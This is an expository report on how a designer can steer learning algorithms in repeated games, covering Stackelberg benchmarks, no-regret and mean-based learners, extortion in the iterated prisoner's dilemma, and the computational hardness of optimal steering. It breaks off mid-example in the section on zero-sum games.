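# Steering a Learning Agent: How a Designer Can Use a Learner's Updates to Reach Good Outcomes

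## The designer, the learner and the learner's update rule

Steering a learning agent means choosing how to act towards it partly to influence what it does later. The agent tries actions, observes the rewards, and shifts towards the actions that have brought high rewards. Anyone who interacts with it repeatedly supplies part of this experience, and so has some influence over what it ends up learning. The subject draws on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses, and online learning, the branch of computer science that studies how to choose well round after round without knowing what comes next.

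The setting is usually commercial. Learning algorithms now bid in advertising auctions, set prices and allocate computing resources. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos point out in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) that the other party is often a planner that knows how the algorithm behaves. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), Braverman, Mao and colleagues asked how a seller should run its auctions when the buyer simply learns what to bid. The question had practical relevance because earlier data from the search engine Bing showed most bidders behaving much as such a learner would.

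This report calls the steering party the designer. Papers call it the optimizer, principal, leader, mediator or shaper, depending on the field. The learner is the party whose behaviour changes with experience, and its update rule is the function from past experience to next behaviour. A designer can influence the learner through its own moves, through payments, or by deciding when the learner gets feedback. The report covers moves first because they need nothing beyond the game itself. Whether the designer gains from steering is a separate question from whether the learner gains or the two gain together, and the answers often differ.

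### The repeated game

The designer and the learner play for T rounds. In each round they choose actions at the same time, the designer from n actions and the learner from m. If the designer plays i and the learner plays j, the designer earns A(i, j) and the learner earns B(i, j), where A and B are the payoff matrices. Players may also randomise using a mixed action, which assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. A pure action puts all the probability on one choice. If the designer plays the mixed action x and the learner plays y, their expected payoffs for the round are xᵀAy and xᵀBy, the averages of the matrix entries weighted by the probability of each pair of actions. Each player's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs over the rounds, and all rounds count equally.

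The stag hunt is a good first example. Two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but either can catch a hare alone. The designer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Learner hunts stag | Learner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Designer hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Designer hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A best response to x is any learner action with the highest expected payoff against x, and BR(x) is the set of these actions. If the designer hunts stag with probability p, the learner expects 4p from stag and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from hare. Stag is therefore a best response when p is at least two-thirds, and hare is one when p is at most two-thirds.

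Now let the designer commit openly to one mixed action and let the learner best-respond to it. The most the designer can earn per round this way is the Stackelberg value, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg:

V = max over x, and over b in BR(x), of xᵀA e_b

where e_b is the pure action b. In the stag hunt the designer commits to stag, the learner follows, and V is 4. In matching pennies the learner earns 1 when the two coins match and the designer earns 1 when they differ. Any predictable lean in the designer's coin helps the learner there, so the best commitment is a fair coin and V is 1/2. A computer finds V quickly when both matrices are at hand: take each learner action b in turn, solve a linear program for the best x that makes b a best response, and keep the best result.

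V is the standard benchmark for steering because it is what a designer can get from a learner that merely reacts. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) notes that V is never lower than the designer's payoff in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing its action alone. The best commitment often leaves the learner indifferent between two actions. The definition of V assumes that the learner then chooses the one the designer prefers, but a real learner may choose the other. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) therefore has the designer give up a little payoff and play slightly inside the region where the wanted response is strictly best for the learner.

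### What a designer may assume about the learner

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, write the learner as a function:

yₜ = L(t, Bᵀx₁, …, Bᵀxₜ₋₁)

The vector Bᵀxₛ lists what each of the learner's actions would have earned in round s. The rule L maps the list of these vectors to the learner's next mixed action. The assumptions in the literature restrict L, and they differ greatly in how much of the learner's behavior they let the designer predict.

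The tightest update rule is immediate best response, where yₜ is in BR(xₜ) in every round. A designer that knows B then knows the learner's next action exactly, except when there are ties, and gains nothing from considering history. This rule requires the learner to see xₜ before it moves, or guess it perfectly. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) instead considers a follower that runs UCB1, a standard rule that favours actions with a good average reward so far and adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. This follower sees only the reward of the action it took. To plan against it, the leader in the paper's main theorem needs to know both payoff matrices and see how often the follower has tried each action and the average reward it has recorded for each.

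Most learners in this literature keep running totals instead. Let Sₜ(b) be what action b would have earned in all rounds before t, against the moves the designer actually made. The crudest rule plays whichever action has the highest total, which amounts to a best response to the designer's average past behaviour; game theorists know it as fictitious play. Hedge, also called multiplicative weights, softens the choice:

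probability of b in round t ∝ exp(ε · Sₜ(b))

The constant ε sets how sharply the learner reacts, and Braverman and colleagues use ε = √(log m / T). With three actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, ε is about 0.0105. An action 100 points behind the leader then gets about a third of the leader's probability, and one 500 points behind gets about half a percent. A designer that knows B and ε can compute the learner's whole distribution in advance, but the learner still draws its action at random from that distribution.

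Braverman and colleagues saw that their argument needed much less than the exact formula. They called a learner mean-based if it rarely plays an action whose total is well behind:

if Sₜ(b) < Sₜ(b′) − γT for some b′, then the probability of b is at most γ

for some γ that shrinks to zero as T grows. Hedge qualifies because the probability of b is at most exp(ε(Sₜ(b) − Sₜ(b′))), which is tiny once the gap is a fixed fraction of T. The same authors proved it for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, which adds random noise to each total and plays the highest, and for EXP3, a version of Hedge for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took. Against any such learner the running totals predict the next action except when two totals are close. Deng and colleagues treat those m totals as the learner's state, which the designer pushes around with its moves. Only the differences matter, so m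 − 1 numbers suffice, and in the stag hunt the entire state is a single number.

The next two assumptions say nothing about how the learner picks an action. They restrict only how well it does. Regret is the gap between what the learner earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same moves:

regret = max over b of Σₜ xₜᵀB e_b − Σₜ xₜᵀB yₜ

A no-regret learner keeps this gap growing more slowly than T whatever the designer does, so its regret per round goes to zero. The comparison holds the designer's moves fixed, even though the designer might have moved differently had the learner played differently. A learner can therefore have zero regret even when the designer chose those moves to put it at a disadvantage.

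A designer who knows only that the learner has no regret can bound how many times it will deviate from its best response, but can't predict when. Suppose the designer repeats one mixed action against which the learner's action b has a payoff at least κ higher than any alternative. Each round in which the learner plays something else adds at least κ to its regret. With κ = 0.1 and total regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds, the learner plays something other than b in at most 1,000 of them.

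Swap regret is a more demanding test. It compares the learner's earnings with those it would have had under every rule of the form "whenever I played a, play b instead", including rules that replace several actions at once:

swap regret = max over δ of Σₜ [payoff of δ(bₜ) − payoff of bₜ]

where bₜ is the action the learner took in round t and δ sends each action to its replacement. A small case separates the two measures. The designer plays X for 50 rounds and Y for 50. The learner's action a pays 2 against X and nothing against Y, b pays 1 against Y and nothing against X, and c pays 2 against Y and nothing against X. A learner that plays a and then b earns 150. No single action would have earned more than 100, so by the ordinary measure it has nothing to regret. Yet "whenever I played b, play c" would have brought in 200. It had swap regret of 50, all of it from the rounds in which it played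 b.

If a learner's swap regret vanishes, any action b that it plays in a non-negligible share of rounds must be close to a best response to the designer's average behaviour in those rounds. The rounds in which it plays b therefore resemble a Stackelberg commitment, which is why Deng and colleagues could prove that no designer averages more than V against this kind of learner in the long run. A learner can make its swap regret vanish by best-responding to calibrated forecasts of the designer's moves. Forecasts are calibrated if a move given a 30 per cent chance happens about 30 per cent of the time.

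Machine-learning work more often assumes a learner that takes one gradient step at a time. It has a current mixed action and shifts it a little in whatever direction would have paid better against the designer's last move:

yₜ₊₁ = the y that maximises η · xₜᵀB y − D(y, yₜ)

Here η is the step size and D measures how far y is from the current yₜ. With squared distance for D, this is projected gradient ascent, and with relative entropy it is Hedge again. Zhang and colleagues also define a looser class, ascent learners, which requires only that yₜ₊₁ would have earned more than yₜ against xₜ, unless yₜ was already a best response. When the learner adjusts the parameters φ of a whole policy, the step is φ ← φ + η · ∂V_L/∂φ, where V_L is the learner's long-run payoff with the other player's policy held fixed. This is the naive learner, the usual target in work on opponent shaping, where a player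 chooses its policy to influence the other's next update. A designer that knows the step size, D and B can predict the next step exactly. If it knows only that the learner is an ascent learner, it can still predict the direction of the step when the learner has two actions.

The last case is the black box, a learner that the designer knows only by watching it. At best, the designer has a simulator, which *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a function from the history of play to a prediction of the learner's next mixed action. The quality of that prediction depends on the data behind it. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the designer knows that the learner has no regret but doesn't know its payoffs, no designer strategy can guarantee the Stackelberg value.

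These classes overlap, but they are not all nested. Every no-swap-regret learner is a no-regret learner, because "always play b" is one of the permitted swaps. Deng and colleagues showed that the converse holds when the learner has only two actions, since exchanging them combines the two constant swaps. Immediate best response satisfies both conditions by construction. Hedge, EXP3 and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader are both mean-based and no-regret, but they fail the no-swap-regret condition once the learner has three or more actions. Deng and colleagues found a game in which a designer earns more than V per round against any mean-based learner, which vanishing swap regret would rule out.

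A mean-based learner is not necessarily a no-regret learner. Fictitious play is an extreme case of a mean-based rule, and a designer can predict every action it takes. In matching pennies, the designer can therefore mismatch the learner in every round. The learner earns nothing, but always playing one of its two actions would have matched in at least half of the T rounds, so its regret is at least T/2. The same can happen to any learner that does not randomise its actions. *Weighted Voting Via No-Regret Learning* (2017) makes this point in general terms, and Fikioris and colleagues make it using matching pennies.

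A no-regret learner need not be mean-based either. Projected gradient ascent with a suitable step size has regret of order √T over the whole game and over every stretch of it, but it is not mean-based. Once an action's probability reaches zero it cannot fall further, so the algorithm keeps no record of later bad rounds for that action. A designer can still steer a learner with this short memory. Fikioris and colleagues describe a game with three actions per player in which the designer switches its action whenever the learner puts all its probability on one action. The designer collects about T/2, compared with T/3 from the Stackelberg value.

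### The stag hunt, round by round

The simplest learner that keeps totals plays whichever action would have earned it more in total against the designer's past moves. If the designer has hunted hare for 10 rounds, hare would have earned the learner 2 per round and stag 0. The totals are then 20 for hare and 0 for stag, so the learner hunts hare.

A designer that takes the learner as fixed now chooses the best response to a hare hunter. Hare yields 2 and stag yields 0, so it hunts hare again. The learner's total for stag falls another 2 behind, so the learner hunts hare again too. Both continue this way for ever, getting 2 a round each when they could have had 4. Each side's choice is best given the other's behaviour, but the designer has overlooked that the learner's behaviour depends on the designer's own moves.

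Suppose the designer switches to stag and keeps playing it. Against a stag hunter, the learner's stag would earn 4 and its hare earns 3, so stag closes the gap by 1 per round. The learner keeps hunting hare for 20 rounds, and in each of them the designer earns nothing instead of the 2 it earned before, a total loss of 40. After the twentieth round, both of the learner's totals are 80. If the learner breaks the tie in favor of stag, it switches in the next round (one round later if it favors hare), and from then on the designer earns 4 per round instead of 2. The designer makes up its loss in another 20 rounds and is ahead from the forty-first round after its own switch.

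The tie occurs when the designer has hunted stag in 20 of 30 rounds. That is two-thirds, the share at which stag becomes the learner's best response.

With fewer than 40 rounds left, the designer should stay at hare. A designer that plans to switch to stag should do so early, because each further round of hare adds 2 to the gap and so 4 rounds to the break-even time. If the designer could withhold feedback in the early rounds, it could have kept the gap from opening at all. A designer that hunts stag three rounds in four closes the gap by only 1/4 per round on average and needs 80 rounds to close it, while one that alternates between stag and hare widens it.

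The learner loses nothing during the transition. It earns 3 instead of 2 from the moment the designer switches, and 4 once it switches itself. The pair's joint income drops from 4 to 3 per round for 20 rounds and then rises to 8, so the pair recovers its loss five rounds after the learner switches, when the designer alone is still well short. The designer bears the whole loss but shares the gain, which is one reason to expect less of this benign steering than the pair would want. The game also serves as a small test bed for steering with payments and recommendations, as in the experiments in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026).

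All of these numbers depend on the update rule. The table shows how many rounds the designer must hunt stag before the learner hunts stag with probability at least one half. The gradient learner adjusts only its probability of hunting stag, with step size 0.1.

| Learner | After 10 rounds of hare | After 1,000 rounds of hare |
|---|---|---|
| Best-responds to an announced move | 0 | 0 |
| Plays the action with the higher total | 20 | 2,000 |
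| Hedge | 20 | 2,000 |
| One gradient step per round | 5 | 5 |
| No-regret, rule unknown | no fixed number | no fixed number |

Hedge reaches the halfway mark at the same moment as the cruder rule but gets there gradually. With ε = 0.1, it hunts stag with probability 0.12 when the designer switches, 0.5 after 20 rounds and 0.88 after 40, so it sometimes joins the designer in hunting stag before the halfway mark. The gradient learner's probability of hunting stag fell to zero within a few rounds of hare and stayed there, and it needs the same five rounds to come halfway back whether the run of hare lasted ten rounds or a thousand. After a long run of hare, a designer that mistook a totals learner for a gradient learner would give up on the switch far too early, and one that made the opposite mistake might never try switching.

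### The iterated prisoner's dilemma and extortion

In the prisoner's dilemma, unlike the stag hunt, the two players prefer different outcomes. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. In the iterated version, the same two players play the game many times.

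The method that worked in the stag hunt does not work here. Whatever sequence of moves the designer plays, defection adds more to the learner's totals than cooperation does in every round, so a learner that treats those moves as given never has a reason to cooperate. The designer has to make its moves depend on the learner's, and the learner has to learn at the level of policies, so that it can discover that cooperating now changes the designer's later moves.

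The simplest policies of this sort are memory-one policies, which depend only on the previous round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating: after both players cooperated, after only the player using the policy did, after only the other player did, and after neither did. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is (1, 0, 1, 0). *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* recounts that tit-for-tat became the emblem of fair reciprocity after winning the computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held among strategies from theorists. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a longer memory gives a player no advantage against a memory-one opponent.

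Their main discovery was a family of memory-one policies that fix a relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. One branch is extortion. The designer picks a factor χ of at least 1 and enforces

designer's score − 1 = χ × (learner's score − 1)

so that of everything above the mutual-defection payoff, the designer takes χ parts for each one the learner gets. For χ = 3, one such policy is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). With χ = 1 the shares are equal, and tit-for-tat is a member of the family.

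Press and Dyson derived the result with determinants, but a shorter argument also works. For each of the four outcomes, we start with the designer's probability of cooperating next and subtract 1 if it has just cooperated. Over a long game these differences average to zero, because the designer's average probability of cooperating in the next round equals the share of rounds in which it cooperates. For the policy above, the differences are −4/26, −13/26, 7/26 and 0. In each outcome, the difference equals 1/26 × [(designer's payoff − 1) − 3 × (learner's payoff − 1)]. The expression in brackets therefore also averages to zero, which gives the relation above.

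The learner's score now rises only when the designer's does, and both are highest when the learner always cooperates. In that case, the designer cooperates in 7 of 11 rounds and defects in the other 4. The designer averages 3.73 and the learner 1.91.

Suppose a naive learner that has always defected cooperates once after a round of mutual defection, then returns to defecting. Cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 in that round. The designer responds by cooperating with probability 7/26, and each time it cooperates while the learner defects, it cooperates again with probability 1/2. The learner's one cooperative move therefore brings an average of 7/13 cooperative moves from the designer, each worth 4 more to the learner than mutual defection. The net gain is 28/13 − 1, or 15/13, so the gradient points towards cooperation from the start. Press and Dyson ran the process with a factor of 5 and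 ten different weightings of the learner's steps, plus many more runs that they did not plot. The learner ended at full compliance every time, though they did not prove that it always does.

The table gives scores per round once the learner has settled on its best reply.

| Designer's policy | Designer | Learner | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 6 |
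| Extortion, factor 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 5.64 |
| Extortion, factor 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 5.53 |

Whether extortion is good for the learner depends on the alternative. It nearly doubles the learner's score compared with mutual defection. Compared with tit-for-tat, it cuts the learner's score by more than a third, and the designer gains only part of what the learner loses. The learner's cooperation alone therefore shows very little about whether steering succeeded, since the learner cooperates in all of the last three rows. A claim of success needs the designer's score, the learner's score and the total, each compared with a stated alternative. As χ grows, the designer's score approaches 13/3, but the learner's approaches 1, and its reason to cooperate disappears.

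Another branch of the family lets the designer hold the learner's long-run score at any value from 1 to 3, however the learner plays, though the designer cannot set its own score this way. Press and Dyson suggested that a designer could slowly vary the learner's score according to some arbitrary feature of the learner's last thousand moves. A learner that adjusts its play to raise its score would then drift towards that feature.

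Extortion works on a learner that adjusts to its own score without modelling what determines it. When both sides can extort, the outcome may be more cooperative. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), two neural-network players that had each learned to extort an adaptive opponent moved towards cooperation when trained against each other. A learner that understands what the designer is doing can also refuse, by defecting until the designer offers better terms, which holds both of them to 1 per round. Press and Dyson point out that this can work only if the designer is still watching and willing to change its policy. If the designer has fixed its policy and stopped watching, refusal lowers the learner's score by 0.91 per round without changing the designer's terms.

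## Steering through the designer's own moves when the learner's payoffs are known

A designer that knows both payoff matrices can earn very nearly the Stackelberg value V from almost any no-regret learner, using only its own moves and without knowing the update rule. If it also knows the rule, it can sometimes earn far more, but finding the best sequence of moves in large games may be computationally infeasible.

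### Securing the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues proved that if the learner has no weakly dominated action, then for any ε > 0 the designer can earn at least (V − ε)T − o(T) over T rounds, where o(T) is a term that becomes negligible compared with T. An action b is weakly dominated if some mix of the other actions gives the learner at least as high a payoff as b does, whatever the designer plays.

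Without the condition, the designer can fall short of V. Suppose two of the learner's actions always give the learner the same payoff, but the designer gets 1 from the first and 0 from the second. V is 1 because its definition breaks ties in the designer's favour. But the learner can play the second action forever without any regret, leaving the designer with 0.

The proof starts from the Stackelberg commitment x and the reply b that the designer wants. Against x, the learner may be indifferent between b and something else. Since b is not weakly dominated, Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that the designer has some mixed action x′ against which b pays the learner at least κ more than any alternative, with κ above zero. The designer blends the two and plays

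x* = (1 − δ)x + δx′

in every round. Now b leads every alternative by at least δκ, so a learner whose total regret is at most R strays from b in at most R/(δκ) rounds. In all the others the designer earns V less a small amount proportional to δ, and it can choose δ to make that amount equal to ε.

A small δ lowers the designer's payoff only slightly each round, but it gives the learner only a weak reason to play b, so the learner may stray more often. With regret of order √T, the two losses balance when δ is of order T^(−1/4), and the total shortfall is then of order T^(3/4). For 10,000 rounds that is about 1,000 points, up to constants. The shortfall per round shrinks as T grows, so the guarantee is much more useful in long games than in short ones.

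In constant-sum games, where the two payoffs add up to a fixed number C each round, the designer cannot average more than V per round in the long run. Over T rounds, a no-regret learner earns at least what its best single action would have earned against x̄, the designer's average mixed action, less o(T). Because the payoffs sum to a constant, the learner's best action against x̄ is also the worst one for the designer. The designer therefore earns at most T times the payoff of x̄ against that action, plus o(T). By the minimax theorem, no mixed action guarantees the designer more than V, so its total is at most VT + o(T), however it varies its moves.

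The designer also cannot average more than V in any game if the learner has only two actions or has no swap regret. So no designer can average more than 4 in the stag hunt, and any example of exceeding V needs a learner with at least three actions.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues gave such an example. The designer's payoff comes first in each cell. Their version has a number that shrinks as T grows in place of the 0.1, which is fixed here to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

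| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The designer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which would give the designer a payoff of 2, but an open commitment cannot achieve this. If the designer plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, and the designer gets −2. If the designer plays Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average when the learner plays Right and exactly 0 when the learner plays Left, so V is 0.

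The game now lasts 10,000 rounds, and the designer plays Top for the first half and Bottom for the second. The learner plays whichever action would have earned it the most so far. The three middle columns show these totals.

| After round | Designer's moves in this phase | Left | Mid | Right | Learner plays | Designer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Top | 500 | −5,000 | 0 | Left | 0 | 500 |
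| 5,500 | Bottom | 0 | −4,500 | 0 | Left | 0 | −500 |
| 10,000 | Bottom | −4,500 | 0 | 0 | Right | 9,000 | 0 |

The designer loses nothing in the first half, while Mid's total falls to −5,000. After the designer switches to Bottom, Left keeps the highest total for 500 rounds. Mid is now the learner's best response in every round, but its total is still far below zero, so the learner moves to Right and stays there for the remaining 4,500 rounds. The designer earns 2 in each of those rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. The average approaches 1 as the learner's payoff in the top-left cell is reduced from 0.1 toward 0.

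The plan works on any mean-based learner, though the designer can't always predict the learner's choice. Suppose the designer knows only that the learner gives at most 1 per cent probability to any action more than 100 points behind another. The learner's choice is uncertain in the first 1,000 rounds, in the 200 rounds around the switch from Left to Right, and in the last 100. Even if the designer gets −2 in each of those rounds, it earns more than 5,400 in total. Against Hedge with a step size of 0.0105, it earns about 7,400.

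The learner ends with a total of 0, the same as under the Stackelberg commitment, and no single action played throughout would have earned it more. Durmann and Kleber (2026), in *Mean-based algorithms*, reworked the example from the learner's side and showed that a mean-based learner's regret per round in this game vanishes as the game gets longer. They conclude that such learners are predictable rather than necessarily exploitable, and they point to work on pricing and other games in which both sides can gain. Their conclusion seems right for this game as far as ordinary regret goes. But the learner would have earned another 4,500 points against these same moves if it had played Mid whenever it played Right, so the designer did profit from a mistake. The pair's total payoff also rose from 0 to 9,000, all of which went to the designer.

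*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls a learning algorithm manipulable if there is a game in which a leader can beat the Stackelberg value by a margin per round that does not vanish. Mean-based learners are manipulable, but the designer has to get the timing right. If the game stopped at round 5,500, the designer would have nothing. If it ran past round 10,000 and the designer kept playing Bottom, the learner would switch to Mid and the designer would lose 2 per round. Starting again would be impractical because Left would be 4,500 points behind and would gain only 0.1 per round of Top. Rebuilding its lead would take 45,000 rounds, and the designer would lose 2 in each. A designer that knows in advance that the game will be longer can lengthen both phases.

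Deng and colleagues recast the general problem as a control problem, in which each of the designer's mixed actions moves the learner's totals in a fixed direction. The space of these totals divides into regions according to which of the learner's actions has the highest total. The designer looks for a path from the origin that spends its time in profitable regions while moving in profitable directions. Within one region, only the average of the designer's moves matters, so the designer can replace any stretch of the path there with a straight line.

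Let U* be the highest average payoff of any such path. Deng and colleagues proved that a designer can earn arbitrarily close to U* per round against every mean-based learner, and that no sequence fixed in advance guarantees more than U* against all of them. They conjectured that the best path either has at most one step per learner action or repeats a cycle of that many steps, possibly on a growing scale, but they left open how to find the best path.

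### More than one learner

With two or more learners, even the basic guarantee can fail. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) showed this with games where two learners each choose left or right and each earn 1 if their choices match. The designer has only one action, so it cannot influence the learners.

In D'Andrea's first game, the designer earns 0 when both learners go left and 1 when both go right. The learners happen to start on the left and stay there. Neither has any regret, because a learner that went right by itself would earn nothing. The designer therefore earns 0 forever, even though the Stackelberg value is 1 if we assume the learners settle on the equilibrium the designer prefers.

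A natural response is to be pessimistic and define the value using the equilibrium that is worst for the designer. D'Andrea's second game shows that this isn't pessimistic enough. The designer now earns 0 whenever the learners match, 1 if the first goes left and the second right, and −1 if the first goes right and the second left. Every Nash equilibrium between the learners gives the designer 0 on average. Yet the learners can cycle through three outcomes:

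| Round of the cycle | First learner | Second learner | Designer earns | Each learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | right | right | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | right | left | −1 | 0 |

Each learner averages 2/3, and neither could have done better by always playing a single action or by making any swap. The designer averages −1/3. The learners' choices are correlated because both react to the same history, whereas in a Nash equilibrium they randomise independently.

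The right concept for this is a correlated equilibrium, a probability distribution over joint choices such that no player, once it knows its own part, would gain by switching. D'Andrea defines the correlated Stackelberg value as

v_corr = max over x of the lowest designer payoff in any correlated equilibrium among the learners when the designer plays x

and proves that the designer can secure at least v_corr − ε per round in a long enough game, provided that each learner has no regret about replacing any one of its actions with another. With finitely many actions, this amounts to having no swap regret.

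In the proof, the designer plays the maximising x in every round. By the law of large numbers, the learners' payoffs are then close to what they would be if the designer's average behaviour were exactly x. Since no learner would gain from a swap, the frequencies of their joint choices approach the set of correlated equilibria. The designer therefore gets at least the worst payoff in that set, minus a vanishing error.

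In the second game v_corr is −1/3, so the cycle is the worst possible outcome. The repair lowers the benchmark to a value the designer can secure, but it doesn't give the designer a new way to influence which equilibrium the learners reach.

### Finding the best sequence of moves

Now suppose the designer faces a single learner and knows both payoff matrices, the horizon T and the exact update rule. The designer could try every sequence of moves on a simulated learner, but with n actions there are n^T sequences. Three papers study whether the designer can plan much faster than this exhaustive search. Their negative results all assume that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve.

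Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, studied a learner that uses fictitious play. They showed that a designer that could steer this learner perfectly could also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, a famously hard problem that involves finding a route that visits every node of a network once and returns to the start. But in their games, the only hard part is telling whether the designer's best total payoff is T or at most T − 1, so a designer willing to lose one point could ignore the result. The result also concerns fictitious play, which is not a no-regret rule.

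Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, removed both limitations. They proved that against Hedge no polynomial-time method can always find pure moves that come within cT of the best total, for some fixed c > 0. The proof is a reduction from a version of the travelling salesman problem in which every distance is 1 or 2. The designer's actions are the links of the network, and it gets a positive payoff when it plays the link the learner is playing or one that starts where that link ends, so profitable steering traces out a route. If the designer overuses any point on the route, the learner moves to an action that gives the designer nothing. The argument rules out only methods that guarantee more than about 1069/1070 of the best total, so a method that guarantees 99.9 per cent could still exist.

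In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result to mean-based learners in general and allowed the designer to use mixed moves. But they compared the designer only with the best sequence of pure moves, which makes the designer's task easier and so makes the impossibility result stronger. Their proof reduces from the independent set problem, which is to find a large set of points in a network with no two of them linked.

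The designer's actions are a set-up move and, for each point v, one move to activate v and one to harvest it. The learner has a neutral action that always pays it 0, a rewarding action for each point, and an alarm action for each point and each link. The designer's only income is 1 whenever it harvests v while the learner plays v's rewarding action. Write P for the number of set-up moves so far, A(v) and H(v) for the number of times the designer has activated and harvested v, and N for the number of points. The learner's totals are then

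- rewarding action of v: A(v) − H(v) − P/N
- alarm of v: A(v) − 3P/(2N)
- alarm of the link between u and v: A(u) + A(v) − 3P/(2N)

In a small example with three points u, v and w, only u and v are linked. The game lasts 900 rounds, and the learner plays the action with the highest total. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's schedule starts with 300 set-up moves, then activates each chosen point 150 times and harvests it 50 times.

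| Stage | Rounds | Rewarding action of the current point | Alarm of the u–v link | Designer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up | 300 | −100 | −150 | 0 |
| Activate u | 150 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Harvest u | 50 | falls from 50 to 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Activate w | 150 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Harvest w | 50 | falls from 50 to 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Activate v | 150 | 50 | 150 | 0 |
| Harvest v | 50 | falls from 50 to 0 | 150 | 0 |

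Activating v after its neighbour u raises the link's alarm to 150, far above v's rewarding action, so the learner plays the alarm and the designer earns nothing from harvesting v. Under this schedule, the designer earns a payoff only from an independent set, meaning points that aren't linked to one another (here u and w), and a larger set gives a larger total payoff.

The hard part of the proof is ruling out cleverer schedules, especially those that mix many moves in every round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis track only how much the designer has played each move. Late enough in the game, a point can give a high payoff only if its activation count is at least 0.9 of P/N and each neighbour's count is at most 0.6 of P/N. Because activation counts never fall, a point that has met the first condition stays too active for any of its neighbours to give a high payoff until P/N has grown by half.

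Each such stretch of the game therefore yields an independent set, and the size of the largest one limits the designer's payoff. Anyone who could steer nearly optimally could use the moves to find a large independent set. Irit Dinur and Samuel Safra had already shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks with a large independent set from networks whose independent sets are all at least 128 times smaller.

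The unavoidable loss in this proof is 1/(24r) per round, where r is a large constant from Dinur and Safra's theorem. In the networks with a large independent set, the schedule in the table earns only about 1/(6r) per round, and the loss is a quarter of that. This is substantial, even though the loss is small relative to the maximum payoff of 1.

The argument assumes only that the learner is mean-based, so it applies separately to each fixed deterministic mean-based rule, even if the designer tailors its method to the rule. The learner must respond to sufficiently small gaps between totals, which restricts its step size. Hedge meets this requirement with the usual step sizes. The argument does not cover the one-step gradient learner, which keeps no running totals, and that case is still open.

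These hardness results concern the worst case, in games constructed to make steering hard, with exact payoffs and a number of actions that grows with the horizon. They don't show that steering is hard in the games a designer is likely to meet, or rule out a planner for the three-action game above, where the good plan has two phases. Assos and colleagues list efficient methods for special cases, including learners with a short memory and some auctions and contracts. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make near-optimal steering easy.

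### Why zero-sum games are easier

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a simple method is nearly optimal. In each round, the designer predicts the learner's mixed action and plays a pure best response to it, with no further planning. By the minimax theorem, this earns at least the game's value V per round. The learner's regret guarantee limits the designer's total payoff over T rounds to VT plus the regret bound, whatever sequence of actions the designer plays. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the simple method therefore falls short of the best sequence by at most the regret bound.

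Other games have no such cap because the learner's regret is only weakly related to the designer's income. In the Top and Bottom game, Hedge's regret is about 40 points, while the designer earns 7,400 more than VT.

In zero-sum games the designer may still earn a surplus above VT, though the surplus per round approaches zero as the game gets longer. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) distinguishes two sources of this surplus.

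Passive surplus comes from the time the learner needs to abandon bad actions. The designer plays a max-min action, one that secures V against any reply, and never changes it. The learner starts by spreading its probability over everything it can do, and each of its inferior actions pays the designer more than V until the learner gives it up. For Hedge in continuous time, Assos and colleagues derived the designer's total exactly:

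total = (1/η) × [ln m − ln Σ_b exp(−η C(b))]

Here m is the number of learner actions, η is the step size, and C(b) is what the designer would have earned if the learner had played b throughout. The formula depends only on final totals, so the order of the designer's moves doesn't matter and one constant mixed action is optimal. If k of the m actions are best responses to the designer's max-min action, the total approaches VT + ln(m/k)/η. With three actions, one best response and η = 0.01, the surplus over VT is about 110 points, whether the game lasts 10,000 rounds or a million. A designer with several max-min actions should pick the one with the fewest best responses.

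When every learner action is a best response, as in matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors, passive surplus is zero. The designer can then turn to active surplus, which comes from the fact that the learner reacts one round late. Assos and colleagues work through matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, so that V is 0. The designer alternates between heads and tails:

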